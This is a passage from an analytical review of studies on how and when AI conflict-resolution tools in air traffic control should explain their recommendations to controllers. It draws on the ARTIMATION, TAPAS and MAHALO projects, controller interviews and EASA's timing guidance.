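A display can replace mental work, and this best explains the results as a whole, including both the decreases in workload and the flat results. In the Australian task, the bars do arithmetic that students would otherwise do in their heads, and workload fell when students saw them. The reactor operators benefited when information about a device appeared next to the component it controlled, but not when it appeared on separate screens that they also had to monitor. The robot's longer messages described what it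 was trying to avoid but did none of the supervisor's work, and workload rose.

But people sometimes save work by skipping checks they should have made. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk*, participants could pay to check the advice with a calculator. Those with the more transparent display checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. The airline pilots in the review likewise did less to verify proposed diversions when the system explained more. A controller who stops checking B's level would also report less workload, so a low rating is an improvement only if the controller still notices wrong recommendations.

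How much work a display can save also depends on the operator. A student in these experiments has to calculate which vehicle is better, so the bars save a lot of effort. A display would save less effort for an experienced controller who recognises a conflict at a glance, except on points that the radar doesn't show, such as the AI system's assumption that B will hold its level.

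## What air traffic controllers do with explanations, and when they want them

Air traffic controllers have tried AI systems that propose solutions to conflicts, mainly in three research projects that the European Union funded through SESAR, its programme for modernising air traffic management. Most of the controllers who compared displays preferred to see only the proposed solution while handling traffic. They saw more use for explanations in training and after a shift. But the samples were small, and the researchers mostly recorded controllers' opinions, not whether explanations helped them catch mistakes.

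### A preference for the solution alone

The ARTIMATION project built a tool that resolves conflicts with a *genetic algorithm*. The algorithm starts with many sets of flight paths and scores each set on how long any conflict lasts, how long the routes are and how many instructions the controller would have to give. It keeps mostly the best sets, combines and alters them, and scores the results, repeating these steps until it has a good solution.

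The tool could present this solution in three ways:

- The *black box* display drew the proposed path of each aircraft, marked the instructions along it in order, and gave the smallest distance there would be between the aircraft.
- The *heat map* added what the algorithm had found out about other paths. Green areas showed where an aircraft could safely go and red areas where it would come into conflict, so the controller could also see how long a turn could wait.
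- The *storyboard* showed the solution as a series of pictures, one for each step. It could also include a less efficient alternative and the manoeuvre that would still work if the controller did not act at once.

In *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022) tested the displays in Toulouse with nine experts, each with more than ten years of experience in air traffic control or management. Eight preferred the black box, mainly because they could decide faster with it. One expert said that controllers have "one second to understand the proposal by a tool".

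The experts' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were less one-sided:

| Statement | Black box | Heat map | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| I felt confident when using the tool (trust) | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| The tool improved my awareness of the conflict | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.22 |
| I would like to use this tool in the future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |
| I like the interface | 3.78 | 2.67 | 2.22 |
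| The solution was easy to understand (hard scenarios) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why the system generated it (hard scenarios) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |

The ratings hardly support Hurter and colleagues' conclusion that explanations increased trust and situation awareness. With nine people, the average moves by 0.11 if one person changes one answer by one point. The heat map's advantage in awareness is exactly that large, and its advantage in trust is three points in total across the group.

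The bottom row matters more for judging the explanations. In hard scenarios, the experts gave the same average rating for understanding why the system had generated its solution, whichever display they used. The heat map and the storyboard were meant to explain this, so both seem to have failed. The experts may have been rejecting two poor explanations rather than explanations in general.

Despite its name, the black box also let controllers check quickly whether the aircraft would stay apart, because it showed their paths and the smallest distance between them. Fok and Weld recommend this kind of check. For aircraft A and B, such a display would show A passing behind B, with the distance next to it, but not that this distance depends on B holding its level.

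Several complaints were about the design of the other two displays. Red on a controller's screen normally means something needs immediate action, but on the heat map it only marked paths to avoid. The coloured areas also made it hard to tell which aircraft were in conflict. The experts thought the storyboard would need a second screen or augmented reality.

A later paper from the project, *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024), covers 11 experts and 10 students about to finish their training. It reprints the nine experts' averages, so the two papers probably share many participants and should not count as independent evidence.

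All 11 experts preferred the black box, although one also liked the idea of the heat map. When rating whether they liked each display and wanted to use it, the experts scored the black box higher than the heat map (*p* = 0.021) and the storyboard (*p* = 0.002). Trust did not differ reliably between the displays. Six students preferred the black box for future use, three the heat map and one the storyboard, and the students' ratings of the displays did not differ reliably.

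Some students liked the heat map because it left them free to work out their own solution. The experts tended to already have a solution and compare the AI system's proposal with it. This fits the expertise reversal effect, but the black box also looked more like the tools the experts used at work.

The experiment did not put anyone under the time pressure that the experts gave as their reason. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, then saw one of the displays for 60 seconds before drawing their own solution. They could move on from the display after 30 seconds. The experts were therefore predicting, from their experience with real traffic, how much time the explanations would take.

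### Whether explanations made the task harder

Most of the controllers in ARTIMATION said that needing more time to analyse and double-check explained proposals could raise their workload. Recordings of their brain activity suggest that the heat map slightly lowered it. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared the black box with the heat map in 11 experts and 10 students, using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through sensors on the head. They calculated workload as

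WL = θ(front) / α(back)

where θ and α are the strengths of brain waves in two frequency bands. As mental effort increases, θ at the front of the head tends to rise and α further back tends to fall, so a higher ratio indicates more effort.

The ratio was lower with the heat map (*F*(1,19) = 5.221, *p* = 0.034), by about the same amount for experts and students. But the display had a small effect, accounting for 1.6% of the variation in the measurements (η² = 0.016).

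The lower workload agrees with the simulator experiments in which additional information rarely raised workload. The green areas may have saved participants the effort of imagining other paths. But participants had only one conflict to solve, at least half a minute to look at it, and no radio calls to answer. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure decision speed, decision accuracy or errors, so the lower workload could also reflect less checking.

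The same paper reports that participants were more willing to use the tool with the heat map than with the black box (*p* = 0.048). This contradicts the 2024 paper by Hurter and colleagues, in which the whole group found the black box more acceptable than the heat map (*p* = 0.033). Both results combine answers to the same two statements, about liking the interface and wanting to use it, and appear to come from the same participants.

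Neither paper explains the contradiction. The nine experts' ratings and the interviews both favour the black box, so the reported preference for the heat map is probably unreliable, at least for experts.

Hurter and colleagues also used EEG to estimate whether participants were drawn to a display or put off by it. On this measure, the experts reacted somewhat more favourably to the storyboard than to the black box, although they said they preferred the black box. The researchers suggest that the experts' habits influenced their stated preference more than their immediate reaction. This is only a possibility, because the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.088).

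### What information controllers wanted

The TAPAS project tested two AI systems with operational staff from Spain's air navigation service, one for planning traffic a day ahead and one for resolving conflicts. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues, 2022) describes the results. The planning system helped flow managers, who make sure that no part of the airspace receives more flights than its controllers can handle. It could use a decision tree to explain why it had delayed a particular flight, with arguments for the delay and for an alternative.

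The flow managers found these explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to follow. They said the tool gave too much detail, such as each step of the calculation. They would not consult this detail in operation, they said, but it could be useful for training and certification. They were planning the next day's traffic, so a lack of time in the last minute before a conflict can't explain their view. They also pointed out that CASA, an algorithm that allocates delays across Europe, is a black box to them, but it solves the problem and they already trust it.

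The conflict system looked for conflicts up to ten minutes ahead. For each one, it listed the aircraft, the time and place of their closest approach, and the severity. It also ranked possible instructions, but gave no reasons for the ranking because Valle and colleagues considered the solutions self-explanatory and expected controllers to have little time for more.

The controllers understood this information quickly. Most said that more would not necessarily have improved their understanding, given their experience and the short time available. They would mainly need to know:

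- which aircraft are in conflict;
- how long they have to act;
- how close the aircraft would come;
- the best solution;
- when the aircraft should return to its planned route.

The controllers preferred to see a single solution, with the option of looking for others. In the first runs, the information was on a separate screen, and they found it much more useful once the researchers moved it to the radar screen.

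But the trial never gave controllers reasons for a recommendation, so it can't show that they would ignore them. Valle and colleagues' conclusion that users appreciate explanations in training and stop exploring them later must therefore rest mainly on the planning system. They also conclude that seeing the effect of a solution before accepting it seems more valuable than an explanation. A preview of A's turn could show how far A would be from B and from the third aircraft, but it would be wrong if B had started a climb that wasn't in the system's data.

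Later design work has kept explanations short for live use. Veyrié and Kebir (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe an assistant that gives "concise, actionable rationale cues". They used workshops with expert controllers to establish, among other things, how selective the explanations should be.

### When the controller and the system disagree

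In the MAHALO project, researchers varied how closely recommendations matched each controller's habits (Westin, Borst and colleagues, 2022, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). First, 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden resolved 36 conflicts without help. Four to six weeks later, they received recommendations that followed their own habits, followed the group's habits, or came from an algorithm that ignored both.

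Westin and colleagues analysed data from 18 controllers from Italy and 14 from Sweden. Each recommendation appeared with one of three amounts of information. The simplest display showed a line for the proposed heading. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The fullest also included text that explained the solution and gave its target separation. Every controller worked through all nine combinations in two scenarios.

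Adding information had no significant main effect on any of the measures, which included acceptance, agreement, understanding, workload and response time. If anything, the controllers responded less favourably when they had more information.

In one of the Italian scenarios, when controllers had more information, they agreed more with recommendations based on the group's habits and less with the other two types.

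Westin and colleagues suggest that the extra information helped controllers compare the recommended separation with the one they would normally choose. The legal minimum at these altitudes is five nautical miles between aircraft at the same level, but many controllers prefer to leave more. In the same Italian scenario, the algorithm that ignored controllers' habits aimed for 7.7 miles. With the fullest display, the median change to this distance was 0 miles among controllers who usually chose a similar one and 2.57 miles among the others.

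An explanation that leads people to reject more recommendations may therefore still have worked. Westin and colleagues argue that an explanation should help operators judge if a solution suits the situation, whether or not they then accept it. In this experiment, though, none of the three types of recommendation was designed to be unsafe. When controllers changed a recommendation, they were often replacing one safe solution with another they preferred, which takes time without necessarily improving safety.

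The setting also differed from live control. An AI agent handled the routine traffic, there were no radio calls, and the simulation paused after each response so the controller could give ratings.

In the project's design guidelines, published in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) conclude that explanations are most valuable when the controller disagrees with the system and does not understand what it is doing. When time is critical, they say, controllers generally prefer any workable solution, and knowing the separation it aims for would be enough. They also say that transparency isn't required as long as the system is doing the right thing. However, the controller has to judge whether it is while still handling the conflict.

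In interviews published in 2025, eight licensed controllers from four countries also linked their need for explanations to disagreement. The controllers averaged almost eight years of experience, and three were instructors. The interviewers asked them to imagine a busy sector in which an AI system proposed turning one aircraft and changing the level of another. They then asked whether the controller would need an explanation for each of 11 goals it might serve.

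| Situation | Controllers who said they would need an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report on what they did | 8 of 8 |
| Explaining the decision to a supervisor | 7 of 8 |
| Learning from the AI system | 6 of 8 |
| Understanding why it treated two similar conflicts differently | 6 of 8 |
| Disagreeing with its proposal | 4 of 8 |
| Doubting whether to trust a new system | 1 of 8, and 2 more on request |
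| Agreeing with its proposal | None, but 1 on request |

So seven of the eight controllers needed no explanation when they agreed with the system. Skipping it saves time, and they lose little if they have solved the conflict correctly. But a controller and an AI system can make the same mistake. Suppose the controller has forgotten clearing B to climb. Both treat B as staying level, so they agree on the turn, and the controller has no reason to ask why. An explanation would have included the wrong assumption, but a system that explains its recommendations only after a disagreement would not give one here.

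The controllers were divided about whether they wanted explanations after disagreeing with the AI system. One thought an explanation could completely change the decision, and others wanted to know what the system had seen that they had missed. Another said they usually didn't need to know the reasons once they had rejected a proposal. Some also prioritised deciding quickly over analysing the system's reasoning. Some of these answers apply before the controller has decided, and others apply after.

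Five controllers said an explanation would not help a controller who doubts the system as a whole. One of them argued that someone who distrusts the system will also distrust its explanations.

### Using explanations to find errors

A British experiment shows how controllers can use explanations when they have time to discuss them. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two AI agents run a simulated sector. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides on one instruction at a time, while the other, Falcon, plans the routes of several aircraft together.

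For both agents, coloured circles marked the aircraft that affected a decision, and a list showed recent instructions. Falcon's display also showed its plans.

The circles helped the controllers find mistakes. Hawk had marked an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster one was approaching from behind. The controllers noticed that the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing", and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. Without the circle, they would have seen an odd instruction but might not have known what caused it.

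The controllers still couldn't understand other errors, such as Hawk continuing to give headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own navigation. They appreciated seeing Falcon's complete plans but found the display "a lot to interpret".

Controllers did not always trust an agent when they understood its decision. One controller described becoming increasingly negative about an agent that repeatedly failed to act early on a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that transparency lets controllers judge whether to trust an agent, and that an agent can be transparent and safe but still fall short of controllers' professional standards.

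These findings are preliminary, and the controllers were observing rather than controlling traffic. Someone with 60 seconds to act could not have discussed TomJet at such length. But the marks are quick to read, and an experienced controller might recognise a wrongly marked aircraft at a glance, though Procter and colleagues did not time this.

### Before, during or after live traffic

The interviews give some support for explaining recommendations after the event. All eight controllers wanted explanations to help them write reports, and some hoped that an AI system could replay the traffic, transcribe what people said or cite the relevant regulations. But when they ranked the 11 goals by importance, with 1 the most important, writing reports had a median rank of 9.25. Explaining a decision to a supervisor had a median rank of 9.5, compared with 1.5 for making sure that a recommendation was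 safe.

Several controllers considered reports a matter for managers that doesn't directly affect the quality of live control. The eight controllers' rankings varied so much that the overall differences between the goals were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.098), which is unsurprising with so few people. All eight wanted explanations for reports, but this doesn't show that they wanted other explanations postponed, because controllers can need an explanation for a task they don't consider important.

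Only two of the eight said that explanations for learning from the system, or for comparing similar conflicts, mattered more after operations than during them. One of the two thought live control leaves no room for creativity, because colleagues need to predict what a controller will do. The other six did not say when they wanted these explanations, so their answers don't support either time.

The controllers also described how human instructors had explained things to them. Instructors in a simulator can pause the traffic, point at the radar screen and see whether the trainee is following. During training with live traffic, they explain on the spot or after the session, sometimes with a drawing. When the situation was changing quickly, controllers preferred speech and pointing because written instructions would take too long.

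They said that on-the-spot explanations suit trainees with sharper short-term memory, while others prefer to hear comments afterwards, when they are less overwhelmed. This is plausible given what psychologists know about working memory. But they were describing human instructors, and nobody tested the trainees' memory or compared how much they learned. An instructor can also stop talking when a pilot calls, while an explanation that appears automatically may not stop.

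ARTIMATION's experts likewise saw explanations as more useful outside live control. In the 2022 test, five of the nine were interested in using AI solutions for training, such as to discuss how experts with different goals would resolve the same conflict. In the later discussions, participants thought the displays with more explanation were better suited to training, though they did not agree on which was best. Developers have since built tools for such reviews, including the step-by-step replay in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026).

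### Preference and performance

Controllers know their work far better than most participants in research on explanations, so their preference deserves a lot of weight. It is also unlikely to be an accident of sampling. All 11 experts in ARTIMATION preferred the black box, and if they had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such experts who prefer it would start at 72%. They weren't a random sample, since seven were instructors and the others had moved into research or training, but the main uncertainty is why they preferred it.

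The experts probably objected to the explanations in large part because the displays were dense. Hurter and colleagues describe their explanations as dense and complex, and the experts complained about colours and clutter. The experts were not offered a short line such as "assumes B holds level", and an expert who rejects a storyboard may still want one.

Unfamiliarity with the tools may also have contributed. The experts had years of practice with displays that resemble the black box and only a short introduction to the others. Hurter and colleagues doubt that simple training during an experiment can correct for this. Testing whether unfamiliarity mattered would require letting controllers use a new display for weeks and then asking them again.

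The effect of the simulation's low fidelity is harder to assess. The experts said the simulation did not give them a realistic sense of how the tools would affect their work, so their predictions could be wrong. But they had far more time to read than they would in a busy sector, which should have made explanations more appealing. They still preferred the black box, which suggests that lack of time wasn't the only problem with the other displays.

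Small samples are a bigger problem for MAHALO's finding of no main effect. With 18 controllers in one country and 14 in the other, analysed separately, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The main effect also averages over different kinds of recommendations, and the one significant interaction suggests that more information can raise agreement with some kinds and lower it with others.

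None of these projects measured whether controllers reject wrong recommendations more often when they see reasons. A controller can dislike an explanation that helps them catch an error, or like one that misleads them. People also misjudge what affects their performance, as the students in Wilson and colleagues' study did with interruptions.

TAPAS came closest to such a test. In some runs, the researchers made the conflict system malfunction while it was carrying out its own solutions, and the controllers noticed and took over every time. But all the controllers had the same information, so the result doesn't show whether reasons would have helped. A malfunction is also easier to notice than a sensible-looking turn based on an outdated level.

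### Trust before live use, and skill after it

The controllers in ARTIMATION said that they must trust a tool to use it in live traffic at all, so they have to build that trust before or after working traffic, in training, briefings or debriefs, rather than from reasons given with a recommendation.

The results from TAPAS support this for trust in the system as a whole. Valle and colleagues report that trust grows slowly as users see the system provide reliable solutions, and that one bad failure can quickly destroy it. An explanation given during an emergency is a poor substitute for months of experience with the system.

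But a system that deserves trust in general can still be wrong about A and B. Controllers who have learned only that it is usually right have no reason to question the turn. They also need to know how it can go wrong. Participants in ARTIMATION asked for this kind of information, including which variables the algorithm uses and what its limits are. Knowing this prepares controllers to look for a particular error, but they still have to think of it at the right moment.

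Controllers in ARTIMATION also worried that once they trusted the tool, they might carry out its suggestions without checking them and gradually become less able to resolve conflicts themselves. One was reluctant to accept someone else's solution because it might leave him "out of the loop" and unable to recover quickly if something went wrong.

In TAPAS, the same worry made controllers doubtful about letting the system act by itself while they only monitored it. They had passed the malfunction tests, but Valle and colleagues note that this was expected of well-trained controllers. The tests can't show how the same people would perform after years of monitoring.

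Showing reasons with each recommendation would not necessarily prevent this loss. It could keep controllers thinking about the traffic, but they would be reading why aircraft A should turn instead of working out the turn themselves. Two of ARTIMATION's experts warned of a related risk in training, that trainees who see AI solutions too early might copy the system's strategy before developing their own. Instructors could have trainees resolve a conflict first and then show them the AI system's solution and its reasons, but none of the three projects tested this.

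## Shorter, on-demand and postponed explanations

The experts in ARTIMATION rejected heat maps and storyboards, but nobody showed them a line as short as "assumes B holds level". An AI system could also display its reasons only when the controller asks for them or at a quieter moment, or controllers could learn the general rule in training. Developers of assistants for towers, control centres and cockpits have worked on several of these options but have mainly collected operators' opinions, so it is still unclear whether any of the designs improves decisions.

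For the proposed turn of aircraft A, the options would work like this:

| Design | What triggers the explanation | What the controller sees |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | The recommendation | The turn, with "B level" beside it |
| Layers of detail | The recommendation, then hovering or clicking | The turn and one reason, with more underneath |
| "Why?" button | The controller's request | The turn alone until the controller presses the button |
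| Adaptation | A change in measured workload | A few words when busy, full reasons when not |
| Postponement | A break between tasks | The turn now, the reasons later |
| Advance explanation | A training course | The turn alone |

### A few keywords beside the recommendation

Keywords appear automatically and take about a second to read. They use little working memory because the controller can immediately check "B level" against the radar and then forget it.

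*Operationalizing AI explainability using interpretability cues in the cockpit* (Würfel, Papenfuß and Wies, 2024) describes work on interpretability cues for an assistant that recommends actions to airline crews, especially in emergencies. It derives four requirements for the next version from a study of what airline pilots needed from the cues. The requirements help designers choose the cues' content, but they don't show whether pilots with the cues would reject more wrong recommendations.

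Short wording can be ambiguous. "B level" could mean that B is flying level now, that the system assumes it will stay level, or that it is at the same level as A. Controllers who reviewed the task codes in CODA, the assistant that Veyrié and Kebir describe, complained that users would need to know "what each thing means". Working out an abbreviation may take a controller longer than reading the sentence it replaced.

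The developer also has to decide which reason to show. If there is room for only one, the assumption most likely to be wrong is probably more useful than whatever weighed most in the calculation, such as the third aircraft above A. Mentioning that aircraft may persuade the controller that a turn is better than a climb, but it doesn't help them notice that B has a new clearance.

### Layers of detail

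A layered display shows the shortest explanation first and lets the operator open longer ones. Venditti, Minaskan and colleagues (2025), in *Construal Level Theory (CLT) for Designing Operational Explainability for Human-AI Teaming Interfaces*, describe one for the tower at Alicante airport in Spain. Their Intelligent Sequence Assistant (ISA) suggests the order in which aircraft should use the single runway.

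ISA first estimates when each arriving aircraft will land, using a model trained on data. An optimisation program then looks for the order in which the last aircraft in the queue can land or take off as early as possible. The order may change when an arriving aircraft changes speed or a departing one starts its engines. The display has four levels, each containing the ones above it:

| Level | What it adds | When | Target reading time |
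|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overview of expected arrivals and departures | Before or during work | Under 5 seconds |
| 2 | The new order and the main reason for it | During work | Under 10 seconds |
| 3 | The data that led to the change | During work | Under 1 minute |
| 4 | A log of all changes in the session | After work | 1 to 5 minutes |

Each aircraft's position in the queue appears as a magenta number on its electronic strip. Controllers hover over the number for level 2 and click on it for level 3.

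The idea for the levels comes from *construal level theory*, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman. According to this theory, people think about distant events in general terms and about near ones in concrete detail. McDermott and Folds had used the theory to arrange information for military commanders in six levels, which took from about 10 seconds to more than an hour to absorb. Venditti and colleagues adapted the times to tower work and removed levels that controllers found unnecessary.

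The theory does little to justify the result, though. It implies that people think about near events in detail, yet ISA shows the least information when a change affects the next landing, which is the nearest event. The levels actually depend on how much time the controller has, which is a sensible basis even without the theory.

The wording of level 2 shows how much a short explanation can leave out. After trying several versions, Venditti and colleagues chose the simplest, "Expected time to use the runway", followed by a time. If two aircraft swap places, the text also names the other aircraft. A controller may spot an error by comparing the time with their own estimate. But the time is itself a result of the optimisation, and it's not clear from the text whether the order changed because an arrival slowed down or a departure was ready early.

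Layered explanations put little load on working memory as long as the controller stays at the top level. Opening level 3 during a task can interrupt the controller for up to a minute, which would use the whole time budget for A and B. The design fails if the controller doesn't open the level that contains the important fact. Venditti and colleagues expect that at peak times controllers will need only the recommended order and a brief explanation, so anything that could reveal an error has to be on level 2.

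The design was tested in early sessions with simple prototypes. Its reading times are targets, and nobody had yet measured whether controllers could meet them in real traffic.

### A "Why?" button

With a "Why?" button, the controller sees only the recommendation until they ask for the reasons. They can finish a radio call before asking, and a similar moment to prepare helped people resume their task in Hodgetts and Jones's experiments. A controller who never presses the button has nothing extra to read or remember.

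But people ask for reasons only when they suspect there is something to find out. The interviews with eight controllers suggested that they rarely suspect this when they agree with the AI system, so a controller who has forgotten B's clearance would not press the button. The button therefore helps most with disagreements the controller has already noticed, and least with errors that the controller and the system share.

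When the system's confidence is low, it could highlight the button. This would catch some errors but not the one about B, because the system has no record of the new clearance and so would not lower its confidence. Showing the assumption every time is safer, since it doesn't depend on the system detecting a problem or the controller suspecting one.

CODA combines a short automatic message with details on request. Veyrié and Kebir list five questions for these explanations to answer:

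- What changed?
- Which flight or task does it affect?
- Why now?
- What happens next?
- What can I do?

These questions suit a controller with little time better than an account of the algorithm would. However, CODA handles only routine tasks, such as changing an aircraft's transponder code, and its design excludes conflicts between aircraft. Its messages explain why the assistant proposes taking over a task, for instance because it predicts heavy traffic, but not why a particular turn is safe. CODA is therefore only indirect evidence for using this combination for conflict advice.

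### Adapting to the operator's workload

An adaptive system would automatically adjust how much it explains. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* proposes basing this on the operator's brain activity, heart activity and eye movements. The system would use these signals to estimate workload, stress and emotion, and combine these estimates with its own recent performance to estimate how much the operator trusts it.

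The estimate uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a value can belong partly to two categories. For example, 0.7 on a workload scale from 0 to 1 would count as two-thirds "high" and one-third "medium". One rule sets trust to low if workload is high or emotion is negative. The system would use this estimate to choose the timing, length, detail and form of each explanation.

The paper recommends explanations of 2 to 3 seconds when workload is high. It cites earlier research for this advice but does not test it. The whole framework is conceptual, and the paper leaves building and evaluating it to future work, for instance in simulated emergencies.

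At three words per second, 2 to 3 seconds is enough for six to nine words. "Assumes B holds level and speed" has six. The paper's example for the operator of a search drone, "Clear path detected. High certainty," is also short enough, but it gives the operator nothing to check. If the operator is stressed because the system is making a mistake, the message could calm them and so encourage over-reliance.

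The proposal and EASA also disagree about trust. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* recommends more detail when trust is high. EASA's 2024 concept paper suggests that people may accept less detail from a system they trust and ask for more from one they don't. Neither cites an experiment that would settle this. EASA's version seems more plausible for someone who has time to read, but a busy controller who distrusts the system may ignore it.

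CODA uses a more cautious trigger. Veyrié and Kebir describe three indices, for traffic, pending tasks and the controller's mental state, each rated 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high). The system calculates a score for each index from its present value and its predicted value:

S = w₁ × present + w₂ × predicted

The two weights add up to 1. If they are equal, medium traffic now and high traffic soon give a score of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5. The highest of the three scores determines how much the assistant does:

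- In *Manual* mode, it monitors and informs.
- In *Proactive-Light* mode, it suggests taking over a routine task and waits for approval.
- In *Proactive-Strong* mode, it takes over the task unless the controller vetoes this.

The score has to stay above a threshold for a minimum time before the mode changes, and it has to fall below a lower threshold before the mode changes back. Without these rules, a score close to the threshold could make the assistant switch back and forth. If the estimate of the controller's mental state is missing or unreliable, the assistant can't enter the strongest mode.

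Eight expert controllers, all instructors with more than 15 years of experience, each took part in one of three workshops on the design between 2023 and 2024. The prototype gave controllers five seconds to veto. A controller who needs three seconds to notice the message would have two left, enough to read six words but not to check anything. The two experts in the last workshop thought five seconds was "much too short", and said that ten would be better and fifteen better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back until the assistant had begun it.

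Giving an assistant more to do when the operator is busy generally means that it acts most independently when the operator has the least time to check its work. CODA limits this risk by leaving conflicts to the controller, but a system that proposed turns for A and B could not limit it this way.

Adaptation can also fail because the sensors measure the controller's effort, not their understanding of the traffic. A controller who has overlooked a conflict may be calm. If the display changes with workload, the controller also has to work out whether a missing reason means that the system has none or has hidden it because their workload is high.

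The controllers in the workshops wanted changes to be predictable. They asked for five or six minutes' notice of a change of mode, because it would affect their plans. They preferred a simple fatigue warning, with details on request, to a continuous display of their mental state. These requirements are useful, but they come from a few people discussing prototypes. Veyrié and Kebir do not report whether the design improved anyone's performance.

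### Waiting for a break between tasks

The case for postponing explanations comes from experiments on interruptions. In those by Monk and colleagues, for example, students resumed with the wrong step more often after long interruptions than after very short ones. An operator who reads an explanation between tasks has less to forget. Postponing matters most for long explanations, which a controller could hardly read in the middle of a task.

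The effect of postponing an explanation depends heavily on the length of the delay. Suppose the proposed turn appears while the controller is speaking to another pilot, and the system holds back the reasons for five seconds until the call ends. The controller couldn't have given aircraft A an instruction during the call, so the wait does almost no harm. The controller still gets the reasons during the task, when their phonological loop is free. The system could use the radio switch to time the explanation, which would be much simpler than estimating workload from brain activity.

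If the system waits until A has passed B to explain its recommendation, the explanation can no longer affect the decision. The controller also has to recall a situation that has disappeared from the radar, unless the explanation includes a picture of it. But they don't have to compare the reasons with a conflict that is still developing.

However, air traffic controllers rarely have a break between tasks. A controller who has finished with A and B may still intend to resolve another conflict in two minutes, and the students in Wilson and colleagues' 2018 experiments sometimes forgot deferred tasks like this after an interruption. The radar may also look quiet while the controller is planning the next five minutes. A system that counts only radio calls and mouse clicks would wrongly classify this as spare time.

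In heavy traffic, the break may never come. Ten postponed explanations of one minute each, the upper limit for ISA's third level, would need ten quiet minutes. By then, the earliest ones may no longer interest anyone. A system that postpones explanations therefore needs a rule for which ones to drop or save for the debrief.

None of these experiments tested postponing an explanation of an AI recommendation. Their results make it likely that a long explanation does less harm between tasks than during one, but they can't show how much a controller would gain from reading the postponed explanation.

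### Explaining the system in training

Some of the explanation can come weeks before the recommendation. EASA calls this "latent explainability". Users learn in training how the system works so that they can later work out for themselves why it has made a recommendation. They may also need to know how their airline or organisation has customised it.

Advance explanation takes no reading time during the task and almost no working memory until the operator needs it. The operator then has to recall it from long-term memory, prompted by a cue on the screen. A controller who has learned that the system always assumes steady flight may or may not remember this on seeing B's symbol. Training also makes a short cue such as "assumes B level" easier to understand, so advance explanation and short cues work well together.

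What controllers learn about an AI system in training can become outdated when the system changes. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article about aviation training, EASA explains that its proposed rules would not allow AI systems in certified use to keep learning during operations. Developers would train them offline and introduce new versions through a controlled and documented process. Training would then be much more useful as a form of explanation, because what controllers learn would stay valid until the next version, and the organisation would know when to retrain controllers.

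The controllers who reviewed CODA wanted to see the assistant's benefits in demanding sequences of five to ten minutes with significant traffic. They didn't want to "lose time by checking" its work. Training can reduce the need to check routine tasks if it shows where the assistant is reliable. In the case of A and B, though, the controller can't learn from training whether the system has received B's latest clearance.

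### EASA's guidance on timing

EASA's concept paper on machine learning, Issue 02 of March 2024, covers most of these designs. EASA wrote it for developers who will seek approval for AI systems, but does not consider it definitive guidance. Certification rules for large aeroplanes already require flight decks that help prevent crew errors. No equivalent rule covers the design of air traffic control equipment, so the paper has less regulation to build on there.

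Eight of its objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-17, set out what explanations for people such as pilots and controllers should be like:

| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| EXP-10 | Determine the need for an explanation for each output that is relevant to the user's tasks |
| EXP-11 | Present explanations clearly and unambiguously |
| EXP-12 | Make explanations relevant, so that the user can assess whether the decision or action is appropriate |
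| EXP-13 | Choose the level of detail to suit the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust |
| EXP-14 | Let users adjust the level of detail if the system can be customised |
| EXP-15 | Define when explanations are available, considering urgency, the user's needs and the effect on operations |
| EXP-16 | Let users request an explanation or more detail when they need it |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanation is valid for each output that is relevant to the user's tasks |

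Under EXP-14, EASA mentions defaults chosen by the developer, settings chosen by the user, and automatic adaptation within limits. EXP-16 amounts to a "Why?" button. For EXP-15, EASA distinguishes explanations given before an operation, which means in training, from those given during it. It divides the latter according to when the AI system decides or acts:

- **Before:** if the action affects the operation or could startle the user. For example, a crew should know that an AI system is about to lower the landing gear, because this changes how the aircraft performs.
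- **During:** information about strategy and tactics, especially anything with a long-term effect. The more short-term the effect, the more the information belongs before the action.
- **After:** if the situation is time-critical, if the developer has another good reason to wait, if the user asks, or if the explanation serves to reinforce trust and update the user's awareness.

In a time-critical situation, EASA writes, there will be "no need or benefit" for the user in getting an explanation in real time.

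### Is there really "no need or benefit"?

EASA cites no evidence for this statement. The preferences of ARTIMATION's experts partly support it, since the experts wanted only the solution and gave lack of time as a reason. But they were judging displays that take a long time to read. The simulator experiments on transparency don't support a general rule that explanations are useless under time pressure. In Tatasciore and Loft's experiment, for example, transparency improved accuracy, though not enough to make up for a shorter time limit.

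The statement also conflicts with EASA's advice on EXP-13, two pages earlier, that users need *concise* explanations in more time-critical situations. That advice fits the evidence better because it allows for a one-line explanation that takes two seconds to read.

The statement is even harder to reconcile with EXP-12. If the controller has 60 seconds to accept or reject A's turn, they have to assess it in that time. An explanation given afterwards can help them assess the next recommendation, but not this one. EXP-12 is an objective, whereas the statement is only an example in the suggested ways of meeting EXP-15 and EXP-16, so a developer should follow EXP-12 where the two conflict.

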